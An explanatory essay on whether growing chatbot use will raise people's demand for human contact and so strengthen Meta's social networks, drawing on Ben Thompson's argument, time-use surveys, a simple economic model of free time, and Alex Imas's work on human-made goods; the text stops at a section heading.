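# Does Using AI Make People Want More Human Connection, and Would Social Networks Gain?

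## The claim that AI will make social networks more essential

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, published *A Script for Mark Zuckerberg* in July 2026. It is an imagined speech containing what Thompson thought Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, should tell investors on the company's next quarterly earnings call. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Threads, WhatsApp and Messenger, was spending so much on AI that many shareholders wanted to know why.

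Most of the script is about advertising. Towards the end, Thompson's Zuckerberg tells the investors that humans are obsessed with other humans, and says "that obsession and desire are only going to increase" as people interact more with AI. He concludes that "AI is going to make our properties more essential, not less."

The script does not explain why the desire should grow, but Thompson gave a reason the same week on the podcast Sharp Tech, in the episode *Meta's Maddening Messaging* (2026). He argued that people who spend their time talking to a chatbot become more isolated, so a company that connects people has something increasingly valuable. He had already argued in January, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, that people would still want other people even if machines could do every job.

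Meta's public position that month sounded similar, but Meta denied that AI isolates people, whereas Thompson starts by assuming that it does. The News International's *Meta Rejects AI Skepticism* (2026) reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a video that he "couldn't disagree more" with those who think AI will make people less connected. The same words appeared in an advert, part of a wider campaign that Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) described.

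The claim is Thompson's own, and Zuckerberg did not take up the script. According to the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 29 July, he spent his opening remarks on better recommendations and adverts, AI agents that would work for each user around the clock, and selling AI to businesses. In August he published a 6,542-word letter on AI that does not contain the words "advertising", "Facebook" or "Instagram", according to a count by the trade site PPC Land.

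### Chatbots, networks and feeds

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, that people use mostly for tasks and information. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. One product can be both, depending on how someone uses it. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Why AI is the New Social Media*, spoke to a Harvard AI scientist who called ChatGPT one of his best friends. Surveys by the entertainment research firm MIDiA give a rough idea of how common such use is. About one in ten users of generative AI turn to it for companionship or conversation, and about one in five use it to explore personal topics, according to Kahlert (2026), in *Is AI the biggest threat to social platforms?*.

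A social network, in the original sense, is a service where people keep a list of people they know and see what those people post. Facebook started this way in 2004, when Harvard students clicked from one profile page to the next. It later gathered friends' updates into a single feed. What users see on such a network depends on who they know, and if their friends stop posting, there is nothing left to see.

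In a recommended feed, an algorithm instead picks the posts, mostly from accounts the user doesn't know, by predicting what will hold that user's attention. The supply of posts never runs out, and the people on screen don't have to know the viewer exists. Instagram and Facebook now mix both kinds of feed. On the July call, Zuckerberg listed two existing pools of posts, one from friends and accounts that people follow and one from creators they don't follow. He then announced a third, a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" from Meta's new image and video models. Thompson accepts much of this history, and his version of Zuckerberg admits that the public parts of Facebook turned into entertainment.

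Both kinds of feed pay for themselves in the same way. Meta is an attention-based business, meaning that it gives its services away and sells advertisers access to the time people spend on them. Its advertising revenue is, roughly:

users × hours per user × adverts per hour × price per advert

The third term is the ad load. The fourth depends largely on how well the company matches adverts to people who will buy something. Advertising brought in $59.4 billion of Meta's $60.8 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so this formula covers almost everything the company earns. None of its terms depends directly on whether people spend an hour on a friend's news or a stranger's video.

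### Why investors doubt a purely digital company

A share is a claim on a company's profits far into the future. Analysts usually value a company by forecasting its cash flows and discounting them to the present at a rate that reflects their risk (Damodaran, 2026, *The AI Disruption*). They forecast some years in detail and use a single figure, the terminal value, for everything after that.

A company's shares can fall while it reports record revenue, because much of its value can depend on cash it is expected to produce many years later. Suppose a company will produce $100 million in cash next year, the sum will grow by 3 per cent a year for ever, and investors discount at 8 per cent. The company is then worth $100 million ÷ (0.08 − 0.03), or $2,000 million, and only about 38 per cent of that comes from the first ten years. If investors came to expect the same cash for ten years and none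 afterwards, the company would lose about 62 per cent of its value.

AI makes those later years harder to forecast, above all for companies with few physical assets. Investors had long praised Meta as "asset-light", but in Thompson's script this is a weakness, because an asset-light company is a digital one and AI threatens everything digital. The script's Zuckerberg calls this "terminal value risk" and says Meta faces it too.

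Investors had been acting on the same fear since the start of the year. They worried that AI would destroy business models across the digital economy, according to Heise's *From AI hype to AI fear* (2026), and in February Fortune (2026) described repeated sell-offs that had hit software companies, video-game makers and private-credit firms. Damodaran, who teaches valuation, thinks software was an early target because it is profitable, its work follows rules, and little regulation protects it. The Swiss bank Julius Baer preferred companies with cash and hardware because it expected them to keep the terminal value that application makers were losing.

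Others thought the market had overreacted. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, called the sell-off a misguided panic. Mark Schmehl, a fund manager quoted in Morningstar's *What Top Investors Think of the US Software Apocalypse*, distinguished companies that sell only software from companies that use software to support a sturdier business, and put the shopping platform Shopify in the second group. Thompson in effect makes the same case for Meta. A rival with good AI might copy Instagram's code, but he thinks people use Instagram for the other people on it, whom AI cannot generate.

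Meta's shareholders also complained about the cost of its data centres. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%* that the company's quarterly cash flow had fallen by 91 per cent. The concern extended well beyond Meta. By November, a record net 38 per cent of fund managers in a Bank of America survey thought companies were overinvesting in AI, according to *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026). But a company can overpay for data centres and still own a business that lasts, and Thompson's claim about human connection addresses whether Meta's business will last. He has other answers to the complaint about cost, such as renting out spare capacity until Meta can earn more by using it itself.

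The journalist Julia Angwin expressed the doubt about durability most bluntly, in a May 2026 New York Times essay headed "Meta Is Dying". According to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Doesn’t Know What Business It’s In* (2026), she pointed to a fall in daily users from 3.58 billion to 3.56 billion and compared Meta with AOL in 2003, which was still profitable but past its peak. Meta reported 3.6 billion daily users for the following quarter. Changes this small are weak evidence about the 2030s, the period in dispute.

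### Thompson's argument in four premises

Thompson makes the claim in a few lines. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. People strongly want other people.
2. That want grows as they use AI more.
3. Social networks are where they go to meet it.
4. The networks can turn the extra demand into revenue.

If all four hold, AI strengthens the long-run position of companies like Meta.

The script supports the first point with Facebook's early days, when users spent hours looking through one another's pages with no algorithm to prompt them. It bases the second on the isolation Thompson described on the podcast. For the third, he argues that people connect more often whenever connecting gets easier, as happened when Facebook moved from the desktop to the phone. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic can fight over productivity and work while Meta serves people "off the clock". This matters to the argument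 because chatbots used only during working hours would not compete with Instagram for people's evenings.

The fourth premise relies on two episodes from Meta's past. When the company introduced Stories (short-lived photo and video posts) and later Reels (short videos), the price per advert dropped and investors were alarmed. Both times, Thompson says, Meta had created new space for adverts and went on to fill it profitably. Because the services are free, users who want to spend more time on them can do so without paying more, and they see more adverts as a result.

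The script also contains reasons for optimism about Meta that have nothing to do with human connection. AI improves ad targeting. It may also turn ordinary posts into advertising space. On the podcast, Thompson imagined software that spots a handbag in a celebrity's photograph and lets sellers bid to have the bag link to their shop. These changes could increase Meta's profits as he forecasts even if the second premise is false and people's desire for company doesn't change.

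### The rival argument

The opposing case begins from the same want and takes it somewhere else:

1. People want other people, but part of what they want is conversation, comfort and attention, and AI can supply some of that.
2. The more they use AI, the less of the want remains unmet.
3. AI also takes time that would have gone to social networks, and AI-made posts fill the feeds, so the networks become poorer places to find people.
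4. Revenue depends on time and attention, so it suffers.

On this view AI weakens the networks.

Kahlert comes closest to stating the full argument. She writes that AI "is competing with human connection, and by extension, with social platforms themselves", and she expects a flood of new content on the mainstream apps as their owners promote AI tools for making it. Kantrowitz made an early version of the argument in April 2025, writing that as friends' posts faded from Facebook and Instagram, chatbots were starting to take their place by finding things for people on the web and keeping them company while they read. A column in The Irish Times (2025) presented the AI-made video feeds that Meta and OpenAI had launched as a fitting end point for services that began as places to swap updates with friends.

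Kahlert still expects people to need community, but to find it on smaller services such as Discord, where groups talk in their own channels, on Patreon, where fans pay creators directly, and at live events. She could therefore accept Thompson's first premise, and perhaps his second, but still reject his third. She also observes that the turn to entertainment has been profitable, since people who watch passively stay on an app longer and see more adverts. This is in tension with the last step of the rival argument, because a network might earn more money every year while supplying less and less human connection.

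Thompson's argument and his opponents' could also both be wrong, if using AI doesn't change how much people want company. Or each could be right about different people, with some users turning to a chatbot instead of a friend and others logging off wanting to talk to someone. The effect on Meta would then depend on how many people are in each group and how much time they spend on its apps.

### What evidence would bear on each premise

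Survey answers about whether people prefer humans are a weak guide here. In Thompson's own history of Facebook, users protested outside the company's office when it introduced the feed, yet usage soared. People's choices are better evidence for the first premise, especially when a machine offers something just as good. Researchers can show people identical messages or pictures, tell some of them that a person made the item and others that an AI did, and compare the ratings or the prices people will pay.

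The second premise is a causal claim that ordinary usage data cannot settle. If heavy chatbot users are lonelier, chatbots may have isolated them, or lonely people may use chatbots more. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not for weeks, then measuring how much company they want and how much they seek. Both measurements matter because people can want company without seeking it. The same experiments can test the rival claim that AI satisfies the desire for company, and diaries or phone logs can show which people the chatbot users spent less time with as a result.

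For the third premise, the useful figures are about what people do once they open an app. Meta (2026) describes its business as building "the future of human connection". Researchers could test that description by measuring how people divide their hours on Instagram between friends' posts, private messages and strangers' videos, since total hours can't confirm or refute it. They could also measure where people go when they want company, including Kahlert's smaller services and offline places.

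Company accounts bear on the fourth premise. Meta's advertising revenue grew by 27 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but that growth alone does not support Thompson's argument. On the July call, the finance chief, Susan Li, attributed the extra time on Instagram largely to better recommendations, and the higher price per advert to better-performing adverts, a stronger economy and exchange rates. To support the premise, the accounts would have to show that the money came from people who opened the app to find each other.

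## What a rise in demand for human connection could mean

Thompson's prediction that people will want other people more could come true in several ways, some of which wouldn't help Meta. "Human connection" can mean a phone call to a brother, an evening listening to a favourite podcaster, or a bowl from a local potter. More demand for any of these can mean that people miss it, spend more hours on it, or would give up more to get it.

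### Contact, watching and human-made goods

Mutual contact is interaction in which people respond to each other, in person or through a device, such as a dinner or an exchange of WhatsApp messages. Watching people is giving attention to identifiable people who do not respond, such as creators or podcasters. Human-made goods are products and services that people value partly because a person made or delivered them.

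One evening can include all of these. Someone on Instagram may watch a stranger cook, order a scarf from the woman who knitted it, and then answer a friend's message. If the cook replies to a comment from the viewer, the two are in contact until the exchange ends.

Still, demand for one can grow while demand for the others stays the same. A commuter who switches from music to a daily podcast spends more time listening to people talk but doesn't talk to anyone new. A couple who replace their factory-made plates with handmade ones may never meet the potter. A man who joins a choir gains two hours of company a week without watching or buying anything.

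Evidence that people want one of these things doesn't show that they want another. The economist Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, described one of his experiments to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. People offered real money for an art print, and they offered much more if a person had made it than if an AI had, as long as it was the only copy. When Imas's team told buyers that there would be 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while the price of the AI print stayed the same. Imas thinks buyers of the single print felt a connection with the artist. The result is good evidence of demand for human-made goods, which belong to what he calls the relational sector, where a human's involvement is part of what people pay for. But the buyers didn't spend any time with the artist, so the experiment doesn't show whether they want more company.

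### Unmet wants, hours and value

Unmet want for contact is the gap between how much contact people would like and how much they have. Hours of contact are the amount that takes place. The value of an extra hour is what someone would give up for it, in money or in other uses of their time.

A rise in demand for human connection could mean that people have a greater unmet want for contact, spend more time with others, or would pay more for contact, and each can happen without the other two. Suppose Maria has dinner with her sister every Thursday and begins to wish they met twice a week. Her sister is busy and money is tight, so they still meet once a week, and Maria would pay no more for a second dinner than before. Then her employer calls everyone back to the office, and her hours of contact jump, although she wasn't missing her colleagues and wouldn't have paid to see them. A year later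 she gets a pay rise. Her hours of contact and her wish for a second dinner stay the same, but she would now pay for a taxi that gave her an extra hour with her sister, because the fare matters less to her.

Researchers usually measure the unmet want for human connection with loneliness scales. Psychologists generally define loneliness as the distress of having less company, or less close company, than one wants. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had users of the companion app Character.AI rate statements such as "I feel lonely". A lower score could mean that people have found more company or that they have come to want less of it.

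For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people in 2025 and asked what they had done the previous day and, for most activities, who was with them. Americans spent an average of 35 minutes a day socialising and communicating in 2025, down from 41 minutes in 2015. The share who did any on a given day fell from 38 to 30 per cent. In both years, that works out to nearly two hours for each person who socialised, so the average fell because fewer people socialised on a given day, not because those who did spent less time on it.

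Pandey (2026), in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*, looked at 20 years of the same survey and found that time spent socializing fell from 45 minutes to 35. Among people aged 15 to 24, it fell from an hour to 35 minutes. About four minutes of the overall ten-minute decline had occurred by 2015, years before ChatGPT, so chatbots cannot have started it. We can't tell from these figures whether people wanted less company or found it harder to get.

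The diaries' measure of social contact is also poorly suited to a question about Meta. Interviewers record only the main activity, so a conversation while washing dishes counts as housework. The bureau groups social media with video games and other leisure on a computer, a category that rose from 25 to 37 minutes over the decade. An hour of messages between old friends is counted there in the same way as an hour of strangers' videos.

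Economists estimate the value of contact from what people pay or give up for it. *Togetherness in the Household* (Cosaert, Theloudis and Verheyden, 2021) does this for working Dutch couples with children aged 12 or under. These couples have to give up some irregular work to be free at the same time. The paper uses their wages, spending and hours to calculate how much time together must be worth to them for their choices to make sense. The average couple would pay at least €1.22, or 10 per cent of the average hourly wage, to turn an hour of leisure apart into an hour together, and at least €2.08 to do the same with an hour of childcare. These estimates cover only people who already live together, and someone who has seen nobody all week might pay far more.

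Thompson's second premise, that people want human connection more as they use AI more, concerns either their unmet want for connection or the value they place on it. Meta makes its money from the time people spend on its apps. Whether a rise in either would increase that time depends on how people spend their time when AI becomes better company.

### A model of one person's free time

Suppose a person has T hours of free time a day and splits them between human contact, h, and AI, a, so that h + a = T. Let q be the quality of the AI time. If q doubles, an hour with the AI does for the person what two hours did before. The person's well-being is

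U = [0.5 h^r + 0.5 (qa)^r]^(1/r)

The two 0.5s mean that the person gives contact and AI time equal weight. The number r, which can't be more than 1, sets how easily one can stand in for the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution,

s = 1/(1 − r)

The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how readily people swap one thing for another when their relative cost or quality changes. If AI quality rises by 1 per cent, the benefit a person gets from AI per hour of human contact rises by about s per cent. When s is 0, people want AI and human contact in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and when s is infinite, they treat the two as interchangeable.

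To find the best split, compare what one more hour of each would add. Another hour of contact adds well-being at the rate 0.5 U^(1−r) h^(r−1), and another hour of AI at the rate 0.5 U^(1−r) q^r a^(r−1). If one is larger, the person gains by moving time towards it. They stop when the two are equal:

h^(r−1) = q^r a^(r−1)

Dividing both sides by a^(r−1) gives (h/a)^(r−1) = q^r, and so h/a = q^(r/(r−1)). Because r = 1 − 1/s, that exponent equals 1 − s. The rule is therefore

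h/a = q^(1−s)

This example uses T = 5, which is close to the 5.2 hours of leisure and sport that Americans averaged in 2025. At q = 1 the person spends 2.5 hours on each, whatever s is, and the value of an extra hour of contact is 0.5. The table shows what happens when q rises to 4.

| Elasticity s | Hours of contact | Hours of AI | Value of an extra hour of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 0.89 |
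| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.25 |

Better AI has two opposing effects on how much time people spend with friends. A person needs less time with the AI to get what they used to get from it, which leaves more time for friends. But each hour with the AI also gives them more, which is a reason to spend more time on it. The two effects cancel out when the elasticity, s, is 1. Below 1, the first effect is larger and AI is a complement to human contact, meaning that better AI leads people to have more human contact, while above 1 the second effect is larger and AI is a substitute.

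A person who wants a medical question answered and then wants company has a low s. If the chatbot answers well in ten minutes instead of forty, the person can spend the half-hour saved with a friend. Someone who comes home wanting to complain about the boss, and doesn't much mind who listens, has a high s. The same person may have a low s one evening and a high s another.

In the bottom row of the table, contact falls from 2.5 hours to 1, while the value of an extra hour of it rises from 0.5 to 1.25. When q jumps to 4, before the person changes anything, another hour of contact is worth 0.75 and another hour of AI is worth 1.5. Contact has gained value, but AI has gained more, so the person moves time out of contact. As contact gets scarcer, another hour of it becomes worth more, and the person stops moving time when another hour of either is worth 1.25. So Thompson could be right that people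 will prize human company more even if his opponents are right that they will have less of it.

This is only a possibility, and it comes partly from how the formula measures well-being. An extra hour of AI is also worth 1.25, so human contact has not become more valuable relative to AI. The person values free time more. Even that increase can disappear if each unit of well-being matters less to people who already have a lot. For example, if well-being is measured by the logarithm of U, the hours in the table stay the same, but an extra hour is worth 0.2 both before and after. And if s is infinite, the person drops human contact and its value stays at 0.5. The prediction about hours therefore depends only on s, but a prediction about value needs further assumptions, so researchers have to measure what people will give up for human contact.

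Estimates of s for people and chatbots would answer much of this question, but Imas told Patel that economists lack data on how consumer demand responds to changes like these, even for ordinary goods and services. The closest estimates for time are about couples. In *Do you have time to take a walk together?*, Browning, Donni and Gørtz applied the same kind of formula to leisure alone and leisure with a partner, using a 2001 Danish survey that recorded who was with whom. Their central estimates of r were 0.06 for women and 0.29 for men, which convert to elasticities of about 1.06 and 1.41. The data firmly ruled out time alone and time together being interchangeable, since every couple chose some of each.

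If AI time substituted for contact as readily as time alone substituted for time with a partner, quadrupling AI quality would cut contact in the example from 2.5 hours to about 2.4 for women and 1.8 for men. A chatbot that listens is presumably a closer substitute for company than an evening alone was in 2001, so s would be larger. One used mostly for spreadsheets may be a weaker substitute. Based on the Danish figures, modest substitution seems reasonable only as a starting guess.

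### Where freed time goes

The model holds free time, T, fixed, but AI may add to it by taking over chores. When s = 2 and q = 4, the person spends a fifth of their free time with other people, so each hour that AI frees adds 12 minutes of contact. To get back to the original 2.5 hours of contact, the person would need 12.5 hours of free time a day.

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, found evidence that T rises. They followed browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Since people who take up ChatGPT may differ from those who don't, they estimated its effects using predicted adoption, based on the share of each household's 2021 browsing that was of a kind a chatbot could do. Adopting ChatGPT left the time spent on online chores, job searches and study unchanged, and raised online leisure roughly fourfold.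 The economists infer that households got about twice as much done per hour.

Blank and colleagues could observe extra leisure only on a screen, because browsing records don't show time spent with people in person. Research on how people use additional free time suggests that time with friends may not rise in proportion. According to *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, a 1 per cent increase in younger men's leisure goes with an increase of about 2.5 per cent in their gaming and recreational computing, compared with about 1.5 per cent for other groups. In the model, by contrast, extra time is always divided in the same proportions as before. Free time (T) may not even increase. Blank and colleagues cite research by Jiang and colleagues (2025) in which workers whose jobs were more exposed to generative AI worked longer hours.

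Some chores also bring people together. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid ChatGPT users to go without AI for two weeks. Their paper, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, starts from two conflicting possibilities: AI can free time for friends by speeding up work, but it can also replace the colleague someone would have asked for help, or take over an errand that would have involved talking to people. The model assumes people choose contact for its own sake, so it leaves out contact that happens because someone needs something. A person could gain half an hour a day from AI but lose three short conversations without deciding to see less of anyone.

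The model also simplifies by including only two uses of time. In the American survey, television takes up 2.6 of the 5.2 hours, more than four times as much as socialising. AI use could grow a great deal by replacing television, without changing how much contact people have. It could also replace time on Instagram, which would hurt Meta whether or not people saw less of their friends.

### Contact takes two people

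A person can decide alone to spend four hours with a chatbot. Nobody can decide alone to spend four hours with a friend.

An extra hour that AI frees on a Tuesday morning may be worth little to someone whose friends are all busy. *Time as a Network Good* (Young and Lim, 2014) found that unemployed people look forward to weekends much as workers do, even though they have every day free. This is largely because they spend much more time with other people at weekends. They benefit comparatively little from free weekdays, when others are at work. *Nobody to Play With?* (Jenkins and Osberg) found that British working couples in the 1990s were more likely to take part in social activities when suitable companions were available.

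The model can include this if contact lasts only as long as the less willing person wants. Ana and Ben are friends, each with 5 free hours and s = 2, and at first they spend 2.5 hours together. Then Ben gets a much better chatbot, with q = 4, and wants only 1 hour of contact. Ana still has the old one, with q = 1, and still wants 2.5 hours, but they now meet for 1 hour.

Ana's AI and her preferences haven't changed, but she now has an unmet want of 1.5 hours of contact. An extra hour of contact is worth 0.75 to her, up from 0.5, and twice as much as another hour with her chatbot. No unmet want can arise in the one-person model, where everyone can choose freely, but one appears as soon as contact requires someone else's consent.

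Zhang and colleagues raise the same possibility for AI companions. They point out that human relationships are reciprocal, so when users turn to an AI companion, their friends, partners and families lose company and support too. Their study did not measure this effect.

Two people spend more time together only if both want to, but either one can reduce it. If Ben's chatbot had made him want 3.33 hours with Ana, they would still have met for 2.5 hours, because that was all she wanted.

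People like Ana may be the best case for Thompson's second premise. AI has made her want company more, and she may go looking for it. A social network can help her only if it can find her someone else with time to spare. If most of her friends have done what Ben did, she will see plenty of posts but find few people free to talk.

### When tastes and skills change

So far the person's preferences have stayed the same, but using AI could change them. In discussing their survey results, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that companions that are always available and adapt mainly to the user may change what people expect from relationships, until the give and take of human relationships seems like hard work. Their survey did not test this.

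The model can represent such a change by replacing the equal weights with a weight w on contact and 1 − w on AI. The rule becomes

h/a = [w/(1 − w)]^s × q^(1−s)

If w falls from 0.5 to 0.4, contact drops from 2.5 hours to 2 even in the neutral case, where s = 1. Losing social skill would work somewhat differently. The person might want company as much as ever but get less out of each hour because conversations go badly, and friends might become less willing to spend time with them.

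Thompson's own reasoning implies the opposite change, in which isolation makes people want company much as a missed meal makes them want food. In the model, w would rise with AI use. When s = 2 and q = 4, w would have to rise from a half to two-thirds just to bring contact back to 2.5 hours. If it rose less than that, people would want company more than before but still have less of it.

Both changes could happen, at different speeds. Someone might long for company after a week of isolation but be unused to it after five years. An experiment lasting a few weeks would then detect only the longing.

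### Displacement and stimulation

Researchers had a similar argument about the early internet. Kraut, Patterson and colleagues (1998), in *Internet paradox*, followed 169 people in 73 households through their first year or two online and reported that using the internet reduced their social involvement and well-being. They called this a paradox because the participants used the internet heavily to communicate, and communication is generally good for people.

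*Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2007) sets out two rival explanations of how going online might affect teenagers. In both, time with friends improves friendships, and better friendships raise well-being. The displacement hypothesis is that online communication takes time from existing friends and so lowers well-being. The stimulation hypothesis is that it leads to more time with existing friends and so raises well-being.

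The psychologists Valkenburg and Peter surveyed 1,210 Dutch teenagers in December 2005. Those who spent more time on instant messaging also spent somewhat more time meeting their friends, which in turn was linked to better friendships and higher well-being. Time in public chatrooms had no relation to time with friends, probably because 91 per cent often or always used messaging to talk to existing friends, while only 37 per cent used chatrooms that way. All the answers came from a single survey, so, as Valkenburg and Peter acknowledge, sociable teenagers may simply send more messages.

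In the model, displacement is the case where s is above 1, and time with the new technology replaces time with people. Stimulation could mean that s is below 1. But messaging friends does something the model has no term for, because it improves human contact itself, for instance by making it easy to arrange a meeting. Let m be the quality of an hour of contact, which was 1 until now. The rule, with equal weights again, becomes

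h/a = (q/m)^(1−s)

With s = 2 and q = 4, raising m from 1 to 2 increases contact from 1 hour to about 1.67 hours, and raising it to 4 returns contact to 2.5 hours. The outcome depends on whether the technology improves time with people as fast as it improves the alternative.

Unlike a messaging app, a chatbot doesn't put its user in touch with a friend. Valkenburg and Peter argued that displacement was implausible if teenagers went online mainly to keep up with existing friends. They also suggested that messaging helps friendships because it is easier to confide in writing, and confiding builds liking and trust. People can confide in a chatbot just as easily, but then no friend learns anything about them. AI can still raise m, for example by translating between relatives who share no language or helping someone write an apology they have put off for months.

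Gaspar and Glaeser (1996) found the same two forces when they asked, in *Information Technology and the Future of Cities*, whether better telecommunications would make meetings, and so cities, obsolete. They argued that some relationships would move from meetings to the phone, but that people would also form more relationships, many of which would lead to meetings. Their evidence suggested that telecommunications complemented meeting in person, or at least were not a strong substitute for it. The second force depends on the phone connecting people to more people, so a chatbot would need to introduce its users to one another to have the same effect.

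When Kraut and a partly different team followed up with 208 of the original participants after three years, for *Internet Paradox Revisited*, they found that the negative effects of internet use had faded. In a new sample of 406 people who had just bought a computer or a television, internet use was generally associated with more social involvement and higher well-being. By then, more of their friends were probably online. Even so, extraverts and people with plenty of social support had better outcomes from using the internet, while introverts and people with little support had worse ones. If AI follows that pattern, s will be below 1 for people who already have friends to call and above 1 for people who don't, and an average over both groups could show no change in contact.

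## Why human involvement might gain value as AI output becomes cheap

Thompson expects people to want each other more because AI isolates them. The economist Alex Imas reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *What will be scarce?* (April 2026), Imas argues that automation will make people richer, and that richer people will spend more of their money on things whose value depends on another person being involved.

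### From cheap goods to human services

He uses farming as his model. In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers farmed, and today fewer than 2 per cent do. Machines made farms far more productive and food got cheaper, but people can eat only so much, so they spent what they saved on other things. Workers moved to factories and then to services. Farming became a smaller part of the economy even though it produced more than ever.

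Imas expects AI to do the same to everything that a machine can make as well as a person. As those goods get cheaper, people spend the money they save on whatever is still scarce. Human involvement stays scarce because the supply of people is limited and because, in the relational sector, replacing the person with a machine takes away part of what the customer wanted.

The argument depends on income elasticity, which is the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1 per cent. A sector's share of spending grows as people get richer only if its elasticity is above 1. Suppose a household earns £40,000 and spends £8,000, or 20 per cent, on services such as restaurants and music lessons. If the income elasticity is 1.5 and the household's income doubles, that spending rises to about £22,600, or 28 per cent of the new income. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise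 to only about £11,300, or 14 per cent.

Imas offers two kinds of evidence that human services are above that line. The economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri estimated in 2021 that rising incomes explain over 75 per cent of past shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices only about a quarter. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the ratio was much larger for dining out, entertainment and education.

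Prices add to the effect. A music teacher can't teach ten times as many pupils an hour as a century ago, but still has to earn enough to keep teaching, so lessons become expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Imas welcomes it because the expensive sector is the one that keeps people in work.

He opens with Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, then reversed course and hired more baristas. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded customers to stay. This is suggestive, but ceramic cups and better seats are not forms of human involvement.

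Imas also cautions that wages could shrink as a share of all income even while the relational sector grows. He is more worried about poor countries that live by making commodities for rich ones. People who want a tutor or a tailor must also be able to afford one. In earlier work, he showed that demand could collapse if automation pushes wages down far enough, because those who still have money already own most of what they want.

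### Wanting what others can't have

Because of that last danger, Imas's argument depends on a want that doesn't run out. Someone who wants a warm coat can stop after buying one, but someone who wants a rarer coat than the neighbour's has to keep spending, because the neighbour is getting richer too. Imas thinks wants based on comparison are therefore hard to satisfy, and account for more of what people buy once they have met their basic needs.

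He tested part of this with the economist Kristof Madarász. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, propose that people value a thing more if someone else wants it even more than they do and can't have it. In their model, a person who doesn't have to outbid anyone offers

bid = v + α × (expected unmet excess desire)

Here v is what the thing is worth to that person regardless of who else wants it, and α measures how much they enjoy having what others lack. The bracketed term is the largest amount by which any excluded person is expected to value the thing above v, or zero if none is expected to. If a shirt is worth $3 to someone, an excluded person would value it at $7, and α is 0.5, the bid is $5. If the excluded person would value it at only $2, the bid is $3.

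In the first experiment, 118 people from a university pool, who had each earned $15, could buy a T-shirt designed for the laboratory. They wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter then drew a price at random. Anyone who had written a higher figure bought a shirt at the drawn price. People had reason to state their true maximum, because it determined whether they bought a shirt but not what they paid. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one to three people from buying. There were enough shirts for everyone else, so the remaining buyers didn't have to compete for them.

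The median offer was $2.50 when everyone could buy and $5 when some people were randomly barred from buying. This doubling is at the high end of the results. Imas and Madarász summarise the increase as nearly 50 per cent, and the median rose by 50 per cent in a later, anonymous online experiment with an art print.

A second experiment, in which 274 people bid against each other for a single shirt, helps explain why. Excluding people at random raised bids again. But when the experimenters excluded the people who had said they wanted the shirt least, and told everyone so, bids were about the same as with no exclusion. The buyers apparently enjoyed having something that a keener person had missed out on.

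The link to AI comes from the experiment Imas ran with Graelin Mandel on human-made and AI-made art prints, since the other two experiments did not compare people with machines. According to Imas, a human-made print was worth 44 per cent more as the only copy than as one of many, while an AI-made print was worth 21 per cent more. The contrast is weaker than the one he described to Patel, since the AI-made print also gained value from being unique. He thinks it gained less because people assume that AI can always make another.

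Imas extends the reasoning from prints to nurses, teachers, therapists and childcare workers, but these experiments don't support that step very well. Hardly anyone values a nurse because other patients have to do without one. Imas instead explains the value of such jobs by the worker's attention, memory and warmth, which are part of the service. People may well want more of those as they get richer, but an auction of T-shirts doesn't test whether they do.

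Meta can't easily offer exclusivity on a service that billions of people use, and a video that anyone can watch is more like the mass-produced print than the single copy.

### Thompson's version

Thompson had made a similar case in his January essay for Stratechery. He was answering *Capital in the 22nd Century*, in which Patel and the economist Philip Trammell argued that once AI can fully replace workers, whoever owns the most capital will end up owning almost everything. Thompson replied that "humans will still want humans", and that this would create paid work for people simply because they are people.

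He thinks listeners enjoy a podcaster's slips and hesitations because a person made them. He is confident that most people will prefer human lovers to robots, and that courtship will therefore survive, along with the gifts people give to impress each other. He thinks those gifts will have to be unusual and imperfect, because a flawless robot-made present will impress nobody. He also predicts that plentiful, high-quality AI art will make human art "more desirable and valuable, precisely because of its provenance".

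Thompson, who earns his living from a newsletter and podcasts, admits that his optimism is "perhaps self-interested and potentially misplaced". He says in a footnote that he is encouraging his daughter to pursue art while also working hard to build up some capital for her.

The only usage figure in the essay is that Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-made video, had fallen to 59th place in the App Store, behind at least ten social apps built around people. This is weak evidence, since a new app can rank below Instagram because its videos are worse or because people's friends aren't on it, whatever people think of AI.

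His argument about community is stronger, and closer to what a social network offers. A chatbot gives each user a different answer, so two users have nothing in common to talk about afterwards. An essay or a podcast episode reaches thousands of people who can discuss it with each other, so following someone's work leads to contact with other followers. But a company could also use AI to make one series that millions of people watch and argue over.

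### Trammell's doubts

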